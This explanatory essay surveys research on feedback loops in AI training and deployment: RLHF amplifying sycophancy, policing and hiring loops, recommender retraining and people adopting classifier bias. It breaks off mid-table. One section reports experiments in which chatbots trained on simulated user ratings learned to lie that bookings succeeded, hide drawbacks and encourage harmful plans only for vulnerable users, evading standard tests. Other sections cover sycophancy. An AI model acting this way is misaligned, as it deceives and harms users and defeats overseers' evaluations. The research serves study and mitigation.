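OpenAI's account describes its decisions in unusual detail but gives few measurements. The company didn't publish sycophancy scores for the two versions or separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. We know that a model trained partly on user ratings became noticeably more sycophantic, but we have only the company's judgement of how much the ratings contributed.

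### When training raises a behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when a reward will increase agreement, for an idealised form of the training. They use these symbols:

- x is a prompt in which the user states or implies a false belief, and y is a possible answer.
- π_base(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x.
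- r(x, y) is the reward for that answer.
- A(x, y) is 1 if the answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it.
- β is the strength of training. A higher β lets the model move further from its starting behaviour to gain reward.
- Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers.

The ideal trained model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr), then divides by Z so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Answers with more reward become more common at the expense of the rest. It follows that

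average A after training − average A before training = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers. It is positive if agreeing answers have, on average, larger values of e^(βr) than correcting answers. Z is always positive, so training raises agreement exactly when the covariance is positive. The theorem also holds for any other behaviour measured by a bounded score.

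Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 40% of the time, agreement earns 1 unit more reward than correction, and β is 1.

| Answer | Share before | Reward | e^(βr) | Share × e^(βr) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 40% | 1 | 2.72 | 1.09 | 64% |
| Corrects | 60% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 36% |

Z is the sum of the fifth column, 1.69. The covariance is 0.41, and dividing it by Z gives 0.24, which is the rise of 24 points. In the usual kind of reward model, a lead of 1 unit means that raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one only about 73% of the time.

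If the developer now trains the new model for a second round with the same reward and strength, agreement rises from 64% to 83%. This is only an illustration, because the theorem covers a single round. Two such rounds at strength 1 have the same effect as one round at strength 2. If the developer instead trains the original model once more with the same reward, agreement ends at 64% again. The bias would then grow only if it returned in some other way. It could return through fine-tuning, for instance, since OpenAI's example answers come partly from existing models.

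Real developers also collect new ratings between rounds. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four such rounds with a small language model. In each round, a much larger reward model compared the latest answers in place of a human rater, and the researchers trained a new reward model on its choices. They looked for overoptimisation, where the language model finds answers that score well on the trained reward model but not with the rater. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round, especially when the researchers kept all the earlier comparisons, but some remained after the fourth. Restarting from the original language model each round was robust, while with other starting points the model often failed to recover from early mistakes.

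New ratings can therefore correct a reward model that mispredicts what people like, as in the case of "bye". But if people really do like agreement, new ratings won't help, because they will make the reward model predict that preference more accurately. Wolf and colleagues treated their simulated rater as right by definition, so their encouraging result doesn't apply to a biased rater.

The strength of training can even change the direction of the effect. When training is weak, only the average reward of each kind of answer matters. When it is strong, a few exceptional answers can dominate. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while one correction in 20 is excellent and gets 5, and the other corrections get 0. Agreement has the higher average reward, and at a training strength of 0.2 it rises from 40% to 43% of answers. At a strength of 1, the excellent corrections become much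 more common and agreement falls to 18%, so a developer who measures only average rewards could wrongly predict a rise.

### Do people reward agreement?

The theorem depends on whether the reward favours agreement. Shapira and colleagues tested this by adding a user's belief or objection, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts, and this share was similar for three reward models of different sizes.

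The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned model it came from. One weakness is that the generating model was told either to support the user or to put accuracy first, so the two sets of answers may differ in confidence or warmth as well as in agreement, and the reward models may have responded to that.

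Public datasets of human choices suggest that people slightly prefer agreeable answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries. Much of this preference was appropriate because the users' claims were true, but training could still turn it into a general habit of agreeing.

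For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while people in Community Alignment favoured less agreeable answers by 2.3 points. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may share the mistake in it. Chatbot Arena's result fits this idea, since its users rate answers to their own prompts, as people do when they click a chatbot's thumbs-up button. But the datasets also differ in their questions, raters and instructions, so the comparison doesn't test the conjecture.

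A developer can replace human raters with a language model that scores answers against written criteria. Shapira and colleagues suggest this as a way to avoid inheriting raters' biases, but the criteria can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to lead a model judge to favour sycophantic answers. They had a model write scoring criteria for each value without mentioning sycophancy. One set included an instruction to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user is wrong about the facts.

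They trained a small model on these criteria and, separately, on criteria that prioritised the opposite of each value. After 10 steps, agreement in cases that called for a challenge was 0.3 points higher with the emphasised values than with their opposites. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 3 points, in the same direction for all 20 values. For 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. Supportive-sounding criteria can thus introduce a bias that training enlarges, though the effect here was small even for values picked to produce it.

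### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA

The size of the penalty, λ, depends on the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers, m₁, and over correcting answers, m₀. If m₁ is larger, λ is log(m₁/m₀)/β. Otherwise λ is zero, because training wouldn't raise agreement. In the worked example, m₁ is e and m₀ is 1, so the penalty is 1 unit. That exactly cancels the lead, and agreement stays at 40%.

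Many penalties would stop agreement from rising, and a very large one would nearly eliminate it. This one has the advantage of changing the rest of the training as little as possible. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model does, the penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary training. But if the starting model was already too agreeable, the penalty doesn't correct that.

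The penalty also needs a detector that can tell when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. This is hard because people can hint at a belief, and an answer can support it by leaving things out. Strong training may also lead the model to produce agreeable answers that the detector misses. A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one λ for all false-belief prompts, which holds agreement steady only on average. They didn't train a model with either version, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman where subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy when a system picked the best of several answers.

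### How much sycophancy earlier training creates

Most explanations of sycophancy attribute it to training on people's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The first test measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The second measured how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral. The third counted replies to requests for personal advice that reassure the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

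| Test | Model | After pre-training | After SFT | After preference training | Change in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | −5.4 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | +3.3 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | −5.8 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 0.0 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | +2.2 |
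| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | +7.2 |
| Flatters or spares the user | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | −2.4 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | +4.0 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | −0.8 |

In every comparison, the model's sycophancy score before preference training was already at least 92% of its later score. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in another four. The largest late increase came when OLMo 3 trained on tasks with checkable answers, a stage that didn't use preferences. Its tendency to side with the user's opinion rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

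The 92% figure slightly overstates the role of the early stages, because a model that ignored the user's view would still score about 50% on the opinion test. Tülu 3 had 83% of its later excess over that baseline before preference training. The scores also had limited room to rise. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, a reward lead that raises agreement from 40% to 64% raises it from 92% to only 97%. A reward that strongly favours agreement can therefore produce only a small increase late in training.

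Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy in each finished model, then measured how strongly samples of the training data produced it. Fine-tuning and preference data had broadly similar averages, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, and each model's four highest-scoring datasets were all fine-tuning data. In all three preference collections, though, the chosen answers produced the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones, so preference training did select for it, even if its overall effect was small. These measurements are correlations, and more examples don't necessarily mean more influence.

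The two papers disagree about where sycophancy mainly comes from and therefore where developers should try to prevent it. Shapira and colleagues start from the view that it often increases during preference training, so they correct the reward. Yang and colleagues argue that it is largely in place before preference training begins, and they want developers to choose and edit the data for every stage. Their results don't contradict the theorem that agreement rises if the reward favours it and falls if the reward favours correction. Agreement could plausibly rise in some cases and fall in others when it has the higher reward on only 30–40% of prompts.

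Preferences may also have affected the early stages indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the fine-tuning data came from leading commercial models that had already been through preference training. Suppose users' ratings make a commercial model more agreeable, and the developer of an open model then fine-tunes it on the commercial model's answers. The open model will become more agreeable too, and a test of its training stages will show the change happening during fine-tuning, although it began with ratings.

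Open models trained on fixed data can show that a model doesn't need live ratings to become sycophantic, but they can't show how much live ratings add, because their preference data didn't change in response to the models' answers. In a product, the people who rate an answer are usually the ones who asked the question, and the developer may update the reward many times. The heart experiment at Meta is closer to that situation because its three versions differed only in the weight of a live user signal. It found a clear change in tone at a weight of 0.1, but it didn't test whether the model had become more willing to endorse false beliefs.

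### Models that adapt to the individual user

An average score can also miss a model that treats a few people badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran an early test of repeated training on ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the chatbot answered prompts, the simulated users rated it, and the researchers trained it on the best and worst conversations. They tried four situations:

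- Users of a therapy chatbot said that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings for support. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.
- Users were unsure whether to try something risky and gave better ratings later if they did. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
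- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user rewarded them, which isn't realistic for the therapy chatbot. The researchers therefore made only 2% of its users vulnerable to them, and gave those users background details suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful plans with those users and still gave the other 98% appropriate advice. The targeting persisted when the background details didn't say that anyone was gullible.

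The safeguards tested had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but it did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to screen out harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking case, however, the chatbot stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and began to talk people out of booking instead. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the standard tests couldn't distinguish the therapy model from the original.

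Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that the one about risky advice was unrealistic. Real users didn't take part, partly because such an experiment could harm them. The study shows that a model repeatedly trained on ratings can learn to find and exploit a small group of users. It didn't measure how often a commercial chatbot would do so, or how many real users would reward it.

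A model can target people only if it has information about them, and assistants that remember their users now have much more of it. OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured how such information affects models without further training. They gave 14 models a prompt designed to invite undue agreement, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the fictional person asking. When the profile came directly before the question, undue agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

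Adding somebody else's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the increase. When a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the question, undue agreement was only 2.4 points higher than with no added context. Real memories are often sparser and less tidy than these invented profiles, which could weaken the effect. Ratings could strengthen it if people give high ratings to answers a model has fitted to their views and the developer trains on those ratings. The GPT-4o update changed both ratings and memory, but because OpenAI released the changes together, we can't tell how much they reinforced each other.

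## Decisions that determine what the system can learn

An employer finds out how well people do a job only after hiring them. If its screening software turns away someone who would have done well, nothing later reveals the mistake. A bank likewise never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and a police force's records grow where it sends patrols. The result is selective evidence, because the system's decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. Selective evidence drives what Pagan and colleagues call the model loop. The data in such a loop can mislead because of what they leave out, even if every record is accurate.

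Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police records show 55 past crimes in the first and 45 in the second. The police send every patrol to the district with more records, and officers log 10 crimes a day there. After ten days, the records stand at 155 to 45. Assigning the same patrols differently would produce very different records.

| Where patrols go | Records after ten days | First district's share | In the long run |
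|---|---|---|---|
| All to the district with more records | 155 to 45 | 77.5% | approaches 100% |
| In proportion to the records | 110 to 90 on average | 55% | stays at 55% on average |
| Half to each district | 105 to 95 | 52.5% | approaches 50% |

Sending patrols in proportion to recorded crime preserves the original imbalance. The police can discover that the districts are alike only by splitting patrols evenly.

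### How patrol records run away

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop formally. In the model, one officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the patrol finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

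If the districts have the same crime rate, the police could patrol forever without learning this, because the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting numbers. An urn that starts with 55 red and 45 black balls will usually settle between 45% and 65% red. If it starts with one of each, every final share is equally likely.

When one district has more crime, the result is more extreme. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols, because each patrol there adds slightly more records, which attract more patrols. This can take a very long time, however. If the districts start with equal records, the second will have only about two thirds of the total in this model by the time the first district's records have grown a thousandfold.

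The runaway feedback was easier to see in a simulation based on drug use in Oakland, California. Given estimated drug use, one of the two neighbourhoods should have received 57% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, with old records gradually dropping out, the urn model moved towards sending every patrol there. Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crime will occur. Its forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the right split.

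Crime reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't require a patrol. In the example with crime rates of 10% and 11%, the second district should get 52.4% of patrols. If residents' reports make up half the weight of the data, the urn formula gives it 53.6%, much closer to the correct share than the 100% it would get without them. But this assumes that people everywhere report crime at the true rate, whether or not they see police around. Ensign and colleagues note that real reporting is noisy and varies by area.

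The police can correct for uneven patrols by discarding records in proportion to how often they visit each district. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the police drop 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. Suppose every patrol finds one crime. After 100 patrols there are 90 records from the first district and 10 from the second, and the police keep nine from each, so the data correctly show equal crime. Keeping every record and weighting it in inverse proportion to the chance of a patrol wastes less data. Crimes that residents report don't need this correction. The police can apply it without changing the forecasting program, and in the PredPol simulation the resulting forecasts were still noisy but fluctuated around the right split.

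The correction works only if every district has some chance of a visit. It can't help the police whose counts went from 55 and 45 to 155 and 45, because they never visited the second district and have no discoveries from it to keep or weight. The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in one district, the extra records will still be misleading after the correction.

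### Early luck in a hiring game

Exploration means trying uncertain options to learn about them, and exploitation means choosing whatever has worked best so far. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, argued that people who explore too little can come to see differences between groups that don't differ. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested whether language models do the same.

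The study used a game from an earlier psychology experiment. The player advises the mayor of a fictional city on filling 20 kinds of job, from doctor to janitor. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and four applicants, one from each of four invented groups: the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player picks one applicant and immediately learns whether the hire succeeded. The goal is to get as many successes as possible. Unknown to the player, every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

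Wu and colleagues ran the game 30 times for each combination of model and prompt. They tested older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 Flash, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout and three sizes of Llama 3.2. They compared these with seven stronger models: GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-R1. All of the models tested are well behind today's leading models.

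To measure segregation, the researchers sorted the jobs into four classes according to how much competence and warmth people associate with them. For each group they calculated the entropy of its hires, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of the group's hires in each class. Entropy is 2 if the hires are spread evenly over the four classes and 0 if they are all in one. The segregation index is

SI = 2 − average H over the four groups

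An index of 0 means that every group is spread evenly across the classes of job, and 2 means that each group is confined to one class. If each group's hires were split equally between two classes, the index would be 1. Random hiring scores 0.25 because 40 hires are too few to come out perfectly even.

People scored 0.84 on the segregation index, and the seven stronger models averaged 1.39. Qwen came closest to people, scoring 0.89 when it reasoned step by step. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it answered directly, and o3 had the highest score, 1.83. Within each family, newer and larger models segregated more, although newer models generally do better on BBQ, a standard test of bias in single answers. Claude Sonnet 4's index was over eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku.

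The groups usually ended up in different jobs from one run to the next, so most of the segregation came from events in the game. Wu and colleagues also checked for existing associations by asking models to make 400 separate first hires. The index ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, and they concluded that the models had started without any associations because it stayed below 0.25. But with 400 hires, chance produces an index of roughly 0.02, much lower than with 40, so some models probably did begin with slight leanings. When answering directly, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest index and was also the most consistent across runs in giving the same groups the same jobs.

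### Why luck turns into a stereotype

Suppose a model hires a Tufa as its first doctor. The hire will probably succeed, since nine in ten do, which gives the model evidence for hiring another Tufa but none about Aima doctors. If the first Tufa fails instead, the model may switch to an Aima, who will probably succeed, and then keep hiring Aimas. Its record for Tufa doctors then stays at zero successes in one hire. Errors in a group's favour tend to be corrected because the model keeps hiring from the group and records some failures, but errors against a group can last indefinitely because the model stops hiring from it.

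The score doesn't penalize this, because every way of choosing averages 36 successes in 40 rounds. A player who segregates the city completely does as well on average as one who hires at random. Stronger models did worse, perhaps because they find a pattern in chance results sooner and stick to it more consistently, which is roughly the explanation Wu and colleagues give.

They tried many changes to the models, the task and the instructions.

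| Change | Effect on the segregation index |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before each choice | Slightly lower in most models, often without statistical significance |
| A higher temperature, which makes word choice more random | No significant change in three of the four models tested; Qwen fell to 0.91 |
| Other tasks, with no points to win | Averaged 1.13 for placing refugees in cities and 1.26 for assigning conscripts |
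| An agent set-up in which the model assigns people through a tool | 1.11 for GPT-4o and 1.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| A 10% chance of success instead of 90% | Lower, but unevenly: Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 answering directly and 0.31 with reasoning |
| Success rates that varied by job, from 6% to 87% | GPT-4o scored 0.82 answering directly and 0.60 with reasoning |
| Refugees' age and education | Fell by 0.43 with age, 0.59 with education and 0.70 with both |
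| Refugees' hair colour and tattoo shape | Fell by 0.25 with hair colour, 0.44 with tattoos and 0.42 with both |
| An instruction to be fair, an appeal to the model's own values, or a description of the city's values | Sometimes lower, but by much less than with a diversity goal; Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer after the appeal to its values |
| Diversity as an explicit part of the goal | Below random hiring for almost all models and prompts; Gemini remained biased |

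The low success rate probably helped because a model whose first choice fails nine times out of ten is more likely to try someone else. Extra information about candidates let the model attribute a success or failure to other factors, and it helped most when it seemed relevant to the decision.

The diversity goal worked far better than the requests for fairness. Wu and colleagues attribute this to giving the model a concrete, measurable incentive. A request to be fair leaves the original target of successful hires in place, and choosing whichever group has the best record in a job could reasonably count as fair. The diversity goal gives the model a reason to pick a group it has not yet tried in that job, even after a run of successes with another. However, the test somewhat favors the diversity goal, because the index measures something close to how varied the hires are.

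The goal can also be wrong for the situation. When Wu and colleagues secretly made each group best at a different class of job, rewarding diversity lowered the number of successful hires. But even without the reward, models were poor at finding the real differences. In a version where the groups' success rates in a class of job were 90%, 85%, 80% and 75%, GPT-4o and Gemini identified the best group only 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help. Too little exploration may be only part of the reason. Even if 40 rounds were spread evenly, each group would get only two or three hires in each class, too few to tell a 90% success rate from 85%.

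A game like this can show cause and effect that real hiring records can't, because the researchers set the true success rates and so know that the differences the models acted on were false. The game also shows that a model can look fair when tested on single answers and still treat groups very differently after a few dozen decisions.

The result is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice. Employers usually have a CV or an interview, and they take months to learn how a hire worked out. Many screening tools never receive that information. The result applies most directly to an agent that records the outcomes of its decisions and consults them before making the next one. With real groups, existing stereotypes may matter more than new ones. When Wu and colleagues replaced the invented groups with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and used stereotyped jobs, the index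 was between 1.21 and 1.52, and the models assigned groups to jobs much more consistently from run to run.

### Applicants rejected wherever they apply

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies real decisions by software from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for many employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. On average, the models recommended 58% of the applicants for a position. The researchers treat the rest as rejected, because positions received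 about 2,400 applications on average and employers were unlikely to review them all.

US regulators use a four-fifths rule to identify possible discrimination. A position shows adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most-selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the pooled results pass.

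The picture changed when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, as US guidelines require.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations at the most-selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

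Pooling can hide these differences because they cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. The disparities appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model and the games include no questions about race. The figures cover only the roughly 40% of applicants who stated their race, and only positions where at least 30 applicants did.

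Bommasani and colleagues then found that, among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% from all four, and among those who applied to ten, it rejected 4% from all ten. If every position had rejected 42% of its applicants, independently of the others, the figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because some positions were much more selective than others. The researchers' own baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and rejection from every position was more common than that baseline for any number of applications.

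A shared vendor can produce this pattern in two ways. In the simpler one, different companies use the same model, so an applicant gets an identical score from each. The researchers found 42 models that more than one company used, but few people had applied to different employers through the same one. More often, the models were different but relied on the same game results, which pymetrics kept for 330 days. An applicant with an unusual playing style could therefore do badly with several models at once.

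For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected by every employer was close to what independent decisions would produce. This makes the shared vendor a plausible cause of the excess, although the experiment covered only entry-level US jobs and measured callbacks.

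Applying elsewhere could help. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But nobody applies for every job. When the researchers drew only on models connected to the ones people had applied through, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

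Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were and didn't know whom the employers hired. Some applicants whom every model rejected may have been unsuited to the jobs they applied for. The study shows that the models rejected the same applicants more often than chance would predict, but it doesn't show how many of those rejections were mistakes.

When rejections are mistakes, a shared vendor could make them harder to discover. Suppose each employer's software wrongly rejects a capable applicant 30% of the time. If three employers' software makes independent errors, all three will reject her only 2.7% of the time. Otherwise, at least one has the chance to hire her and see that she does well. If all three use the same model, they will all reject her 30% of the time, and none of them will see her work. She then can't become one of the current employees whose results are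 used to train the next model. Her profile might even be among the random ones used in training as examples of what employees in the role do not look like.

This last step is an inference, because the study didn't follow the models through retraining or measure whether missing evidence kept their errors going. Human review could interrupt the process if reviewers sometimes overruled the software, but the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants mostly followed biased recommendations. The size and direction of the bias may also differ for employers who screen with language models, which can, for example, favour applications that a language model wrote.

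### How to isolate the effect of retraining

The pymetrics data include no comparison case without the feedback loop. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its simulation of restaurant recommendations in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. The simulation used the real daily schedules of 8,000 residents in the Chicago area and 4,000 in each of the others, taken from phone location data. Whenever a resident went out to eat, a recommender suggested 20 places within a realistic distance that still had room, and the resident picked one.

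For about three years, the recommender in the main version retrained every week on the residents' previous four months of visits, including visits it had caused. If nobody visited a restaurant during those months, the recommender no longer suggested it. In the control, the recommender trained once, on visits from before the simulation, and everything else stayed the same. Both versions influenced where people went, so any difference between them must come from retraining.

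By the end, between 21% and 71% of restaurants had no visits from the simulated residents over three months with retraining, compared with 5% to 30% without it. The range covers four areas and four recommendation methods. The researchers calculated the part due to retraining as

(share unvisited with retraining − share unvisited without) / share unvisited with retraining

For instance, if 40% of restaurants were unvisited with retraining and 15% without it, retraining would account for 25/40, or 62.5%, of the unvisited restaurants. The actual share was between 55% and 75% for every method in every area. The rest came from how the recommender ranked restaurants after its first training.

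Weng and colleagues also measured how much people of different incomes mixed. Their measure is 0 if a person in restaurants spends equal time around people from each of four income groups, and 1 if the person meets only one group. Boston's residents scored 0.291 on their real visits.

| What the recommender suggests | Accuracy score before use | Income segregation | Restaurants unvisited |
|---|---|---|---|
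| Places the person already visits most | 0.322 | 0.353 | 45.8% |
| Places that share visitors with the person's usual ones | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21.0% |
| Places that similar people visit | 0.271 | 0.225 | 61.8% |
| Places where people in general go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47.1% |

The most accurate method also produced the most segregation in all four areas. People often return to familiar places, so a recommender can score well by predicting that they will, and its suggestions then keep them there. Retraining accounted for 74–79% of this method's increase in segregation over people's real behaviour. But the two methods based on what other people do reduced segregation, and retraining reduced it further. They sent everyone to the same popular places, so the same feedback loop that mixed incomes also left many other restaurants empty.

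The simulation probably exaggerates how completely restaurants disappear. In its main setting, residents always follow the recommendations, so no one visits a restaurant that isn't recommended and puts it back in the data. An "unvisited" restaurant may also still be open, because the measure counts only the simulated residents and not the rest of the city. To make a similar comparison in a live service, a company would need a holdout, a group kept free of the system's influence.

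### What exploration costs

Weng and colleagues tested a remedy that works much like the diversity goal in the hiring game. They added a bonus to each restaurant's score that was larger when fewer residents had visited recently:

new score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × bonus, with the bonus based on 1 / log(2 + recent visitors)

Both parts are first put on the same scale, and λ sets how much the bonus counts. In Boston, the researchers chose the strongest bonus they had tested that reduced each method's accuracy by no more than 15%. The number of unvisited restaurants fell by 54% to 75%. Segregation fell by 4% to 14% under three of the four methods and rose by about 1% under the fourth. These figures come from one simulation per method.

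An alternative that matched each person's suggestions to their past taste for less popular places had little effect on unvisited restaurants, ranging from a 9% reduction to a 1% increase across the settings tested. Most people had rarely visited less popular places, so a list based on their history contained few of them.

A developer who judged the bonus by accuracy on old data would reject it. The bonus lowers that accuracy by moving familiar restaurants down the list, and the old data can't show its benefit, which comes from visits people haven't made yet.

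Mistakes are more serious in hiring than in choosing a restaurant, so the number of trials matters. Suppose an employer's software predicts that 60% of a certain group of rejected applicants would do well, when the true figure is 90%. Ten trial hires would probably reveal the mistake. There is a 74% chance that at least nine would succeed, compared with less than 5% if the software were right. If the software instead predicted 85%, the employer would need roughly 360 hires to detect the difference reliably. A small number of trials can therefore expose a large error, but few employers could run enough on their own to find a small one. Employers that use the same vendor could divide the trials among themselves if they also shared the results.

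## People who adopt a model's errors

Many organisations have a person check a model's output before making a final decision. For example, a recruiter checks the software's shortlist, or a doctor compares a scan with a program's reading of it. If that person catches the model's errors, fewer of them enter the records from which later models learn. But people often over-rely on automated advice, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, and may follow it even when they could have seen for themselves that it was wrong. More slowly, people also start to make the same error on cases where they have seen no advice. Their labels, ratings and decisions then carry the model's bias, although they look like independent human judgement.

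### Learning a bias from a model

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot tested the slower effect in three main experiments. In the first, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and said whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time, a bias of about 3 percentage points.

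The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers. On new sets it answered "more sad" 65.3% of the time, so the bias had grown from 3 points to 15. Noise in the answers seems to explain the increase. The participants were right only 63% of the time, and a classifier that can't find a reliable pattern can score better by favouring the more common answer, like the model that labelled every woman a nurse. The classifier's bias was only 3 points when the researchers trained it on correct labels, with just enough of them changed to create a 3-point bias. When they used random labels, 53% of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" for every set.

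Another 50 people then did 150 trials alone and 300 with the classifier. In each of the 300, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's and could then change theirs. They changed it in 33% of the trials where the classifier disagreed with them. The answers they gave before seeing the classifier's also drifted towards "more sad". These were "more sad" in 49.9% of the trials alone, 50.7% of the first block with the classifier and 61.4% of the last.

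People working alone mostly lose this bias with practice. In the original group, it fell from 6.7 points in the first block of trials to 1.9 points after that. The classifier had learned from all the answers, including the early ones, so people who had outgrown the bias picked it up again from the classifier.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the classifier with 50 people, who studied the original participants' answers and then judged new sets with a bias of about 5 points. Other participants then worked with this group's answers instead of the classifier's. Two further groups got a false description of their partner.

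| Whose answers people saw | Whose they thought they were | Switched when the partner disagreed | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's | Classifier's | 33% | 6.4 points |
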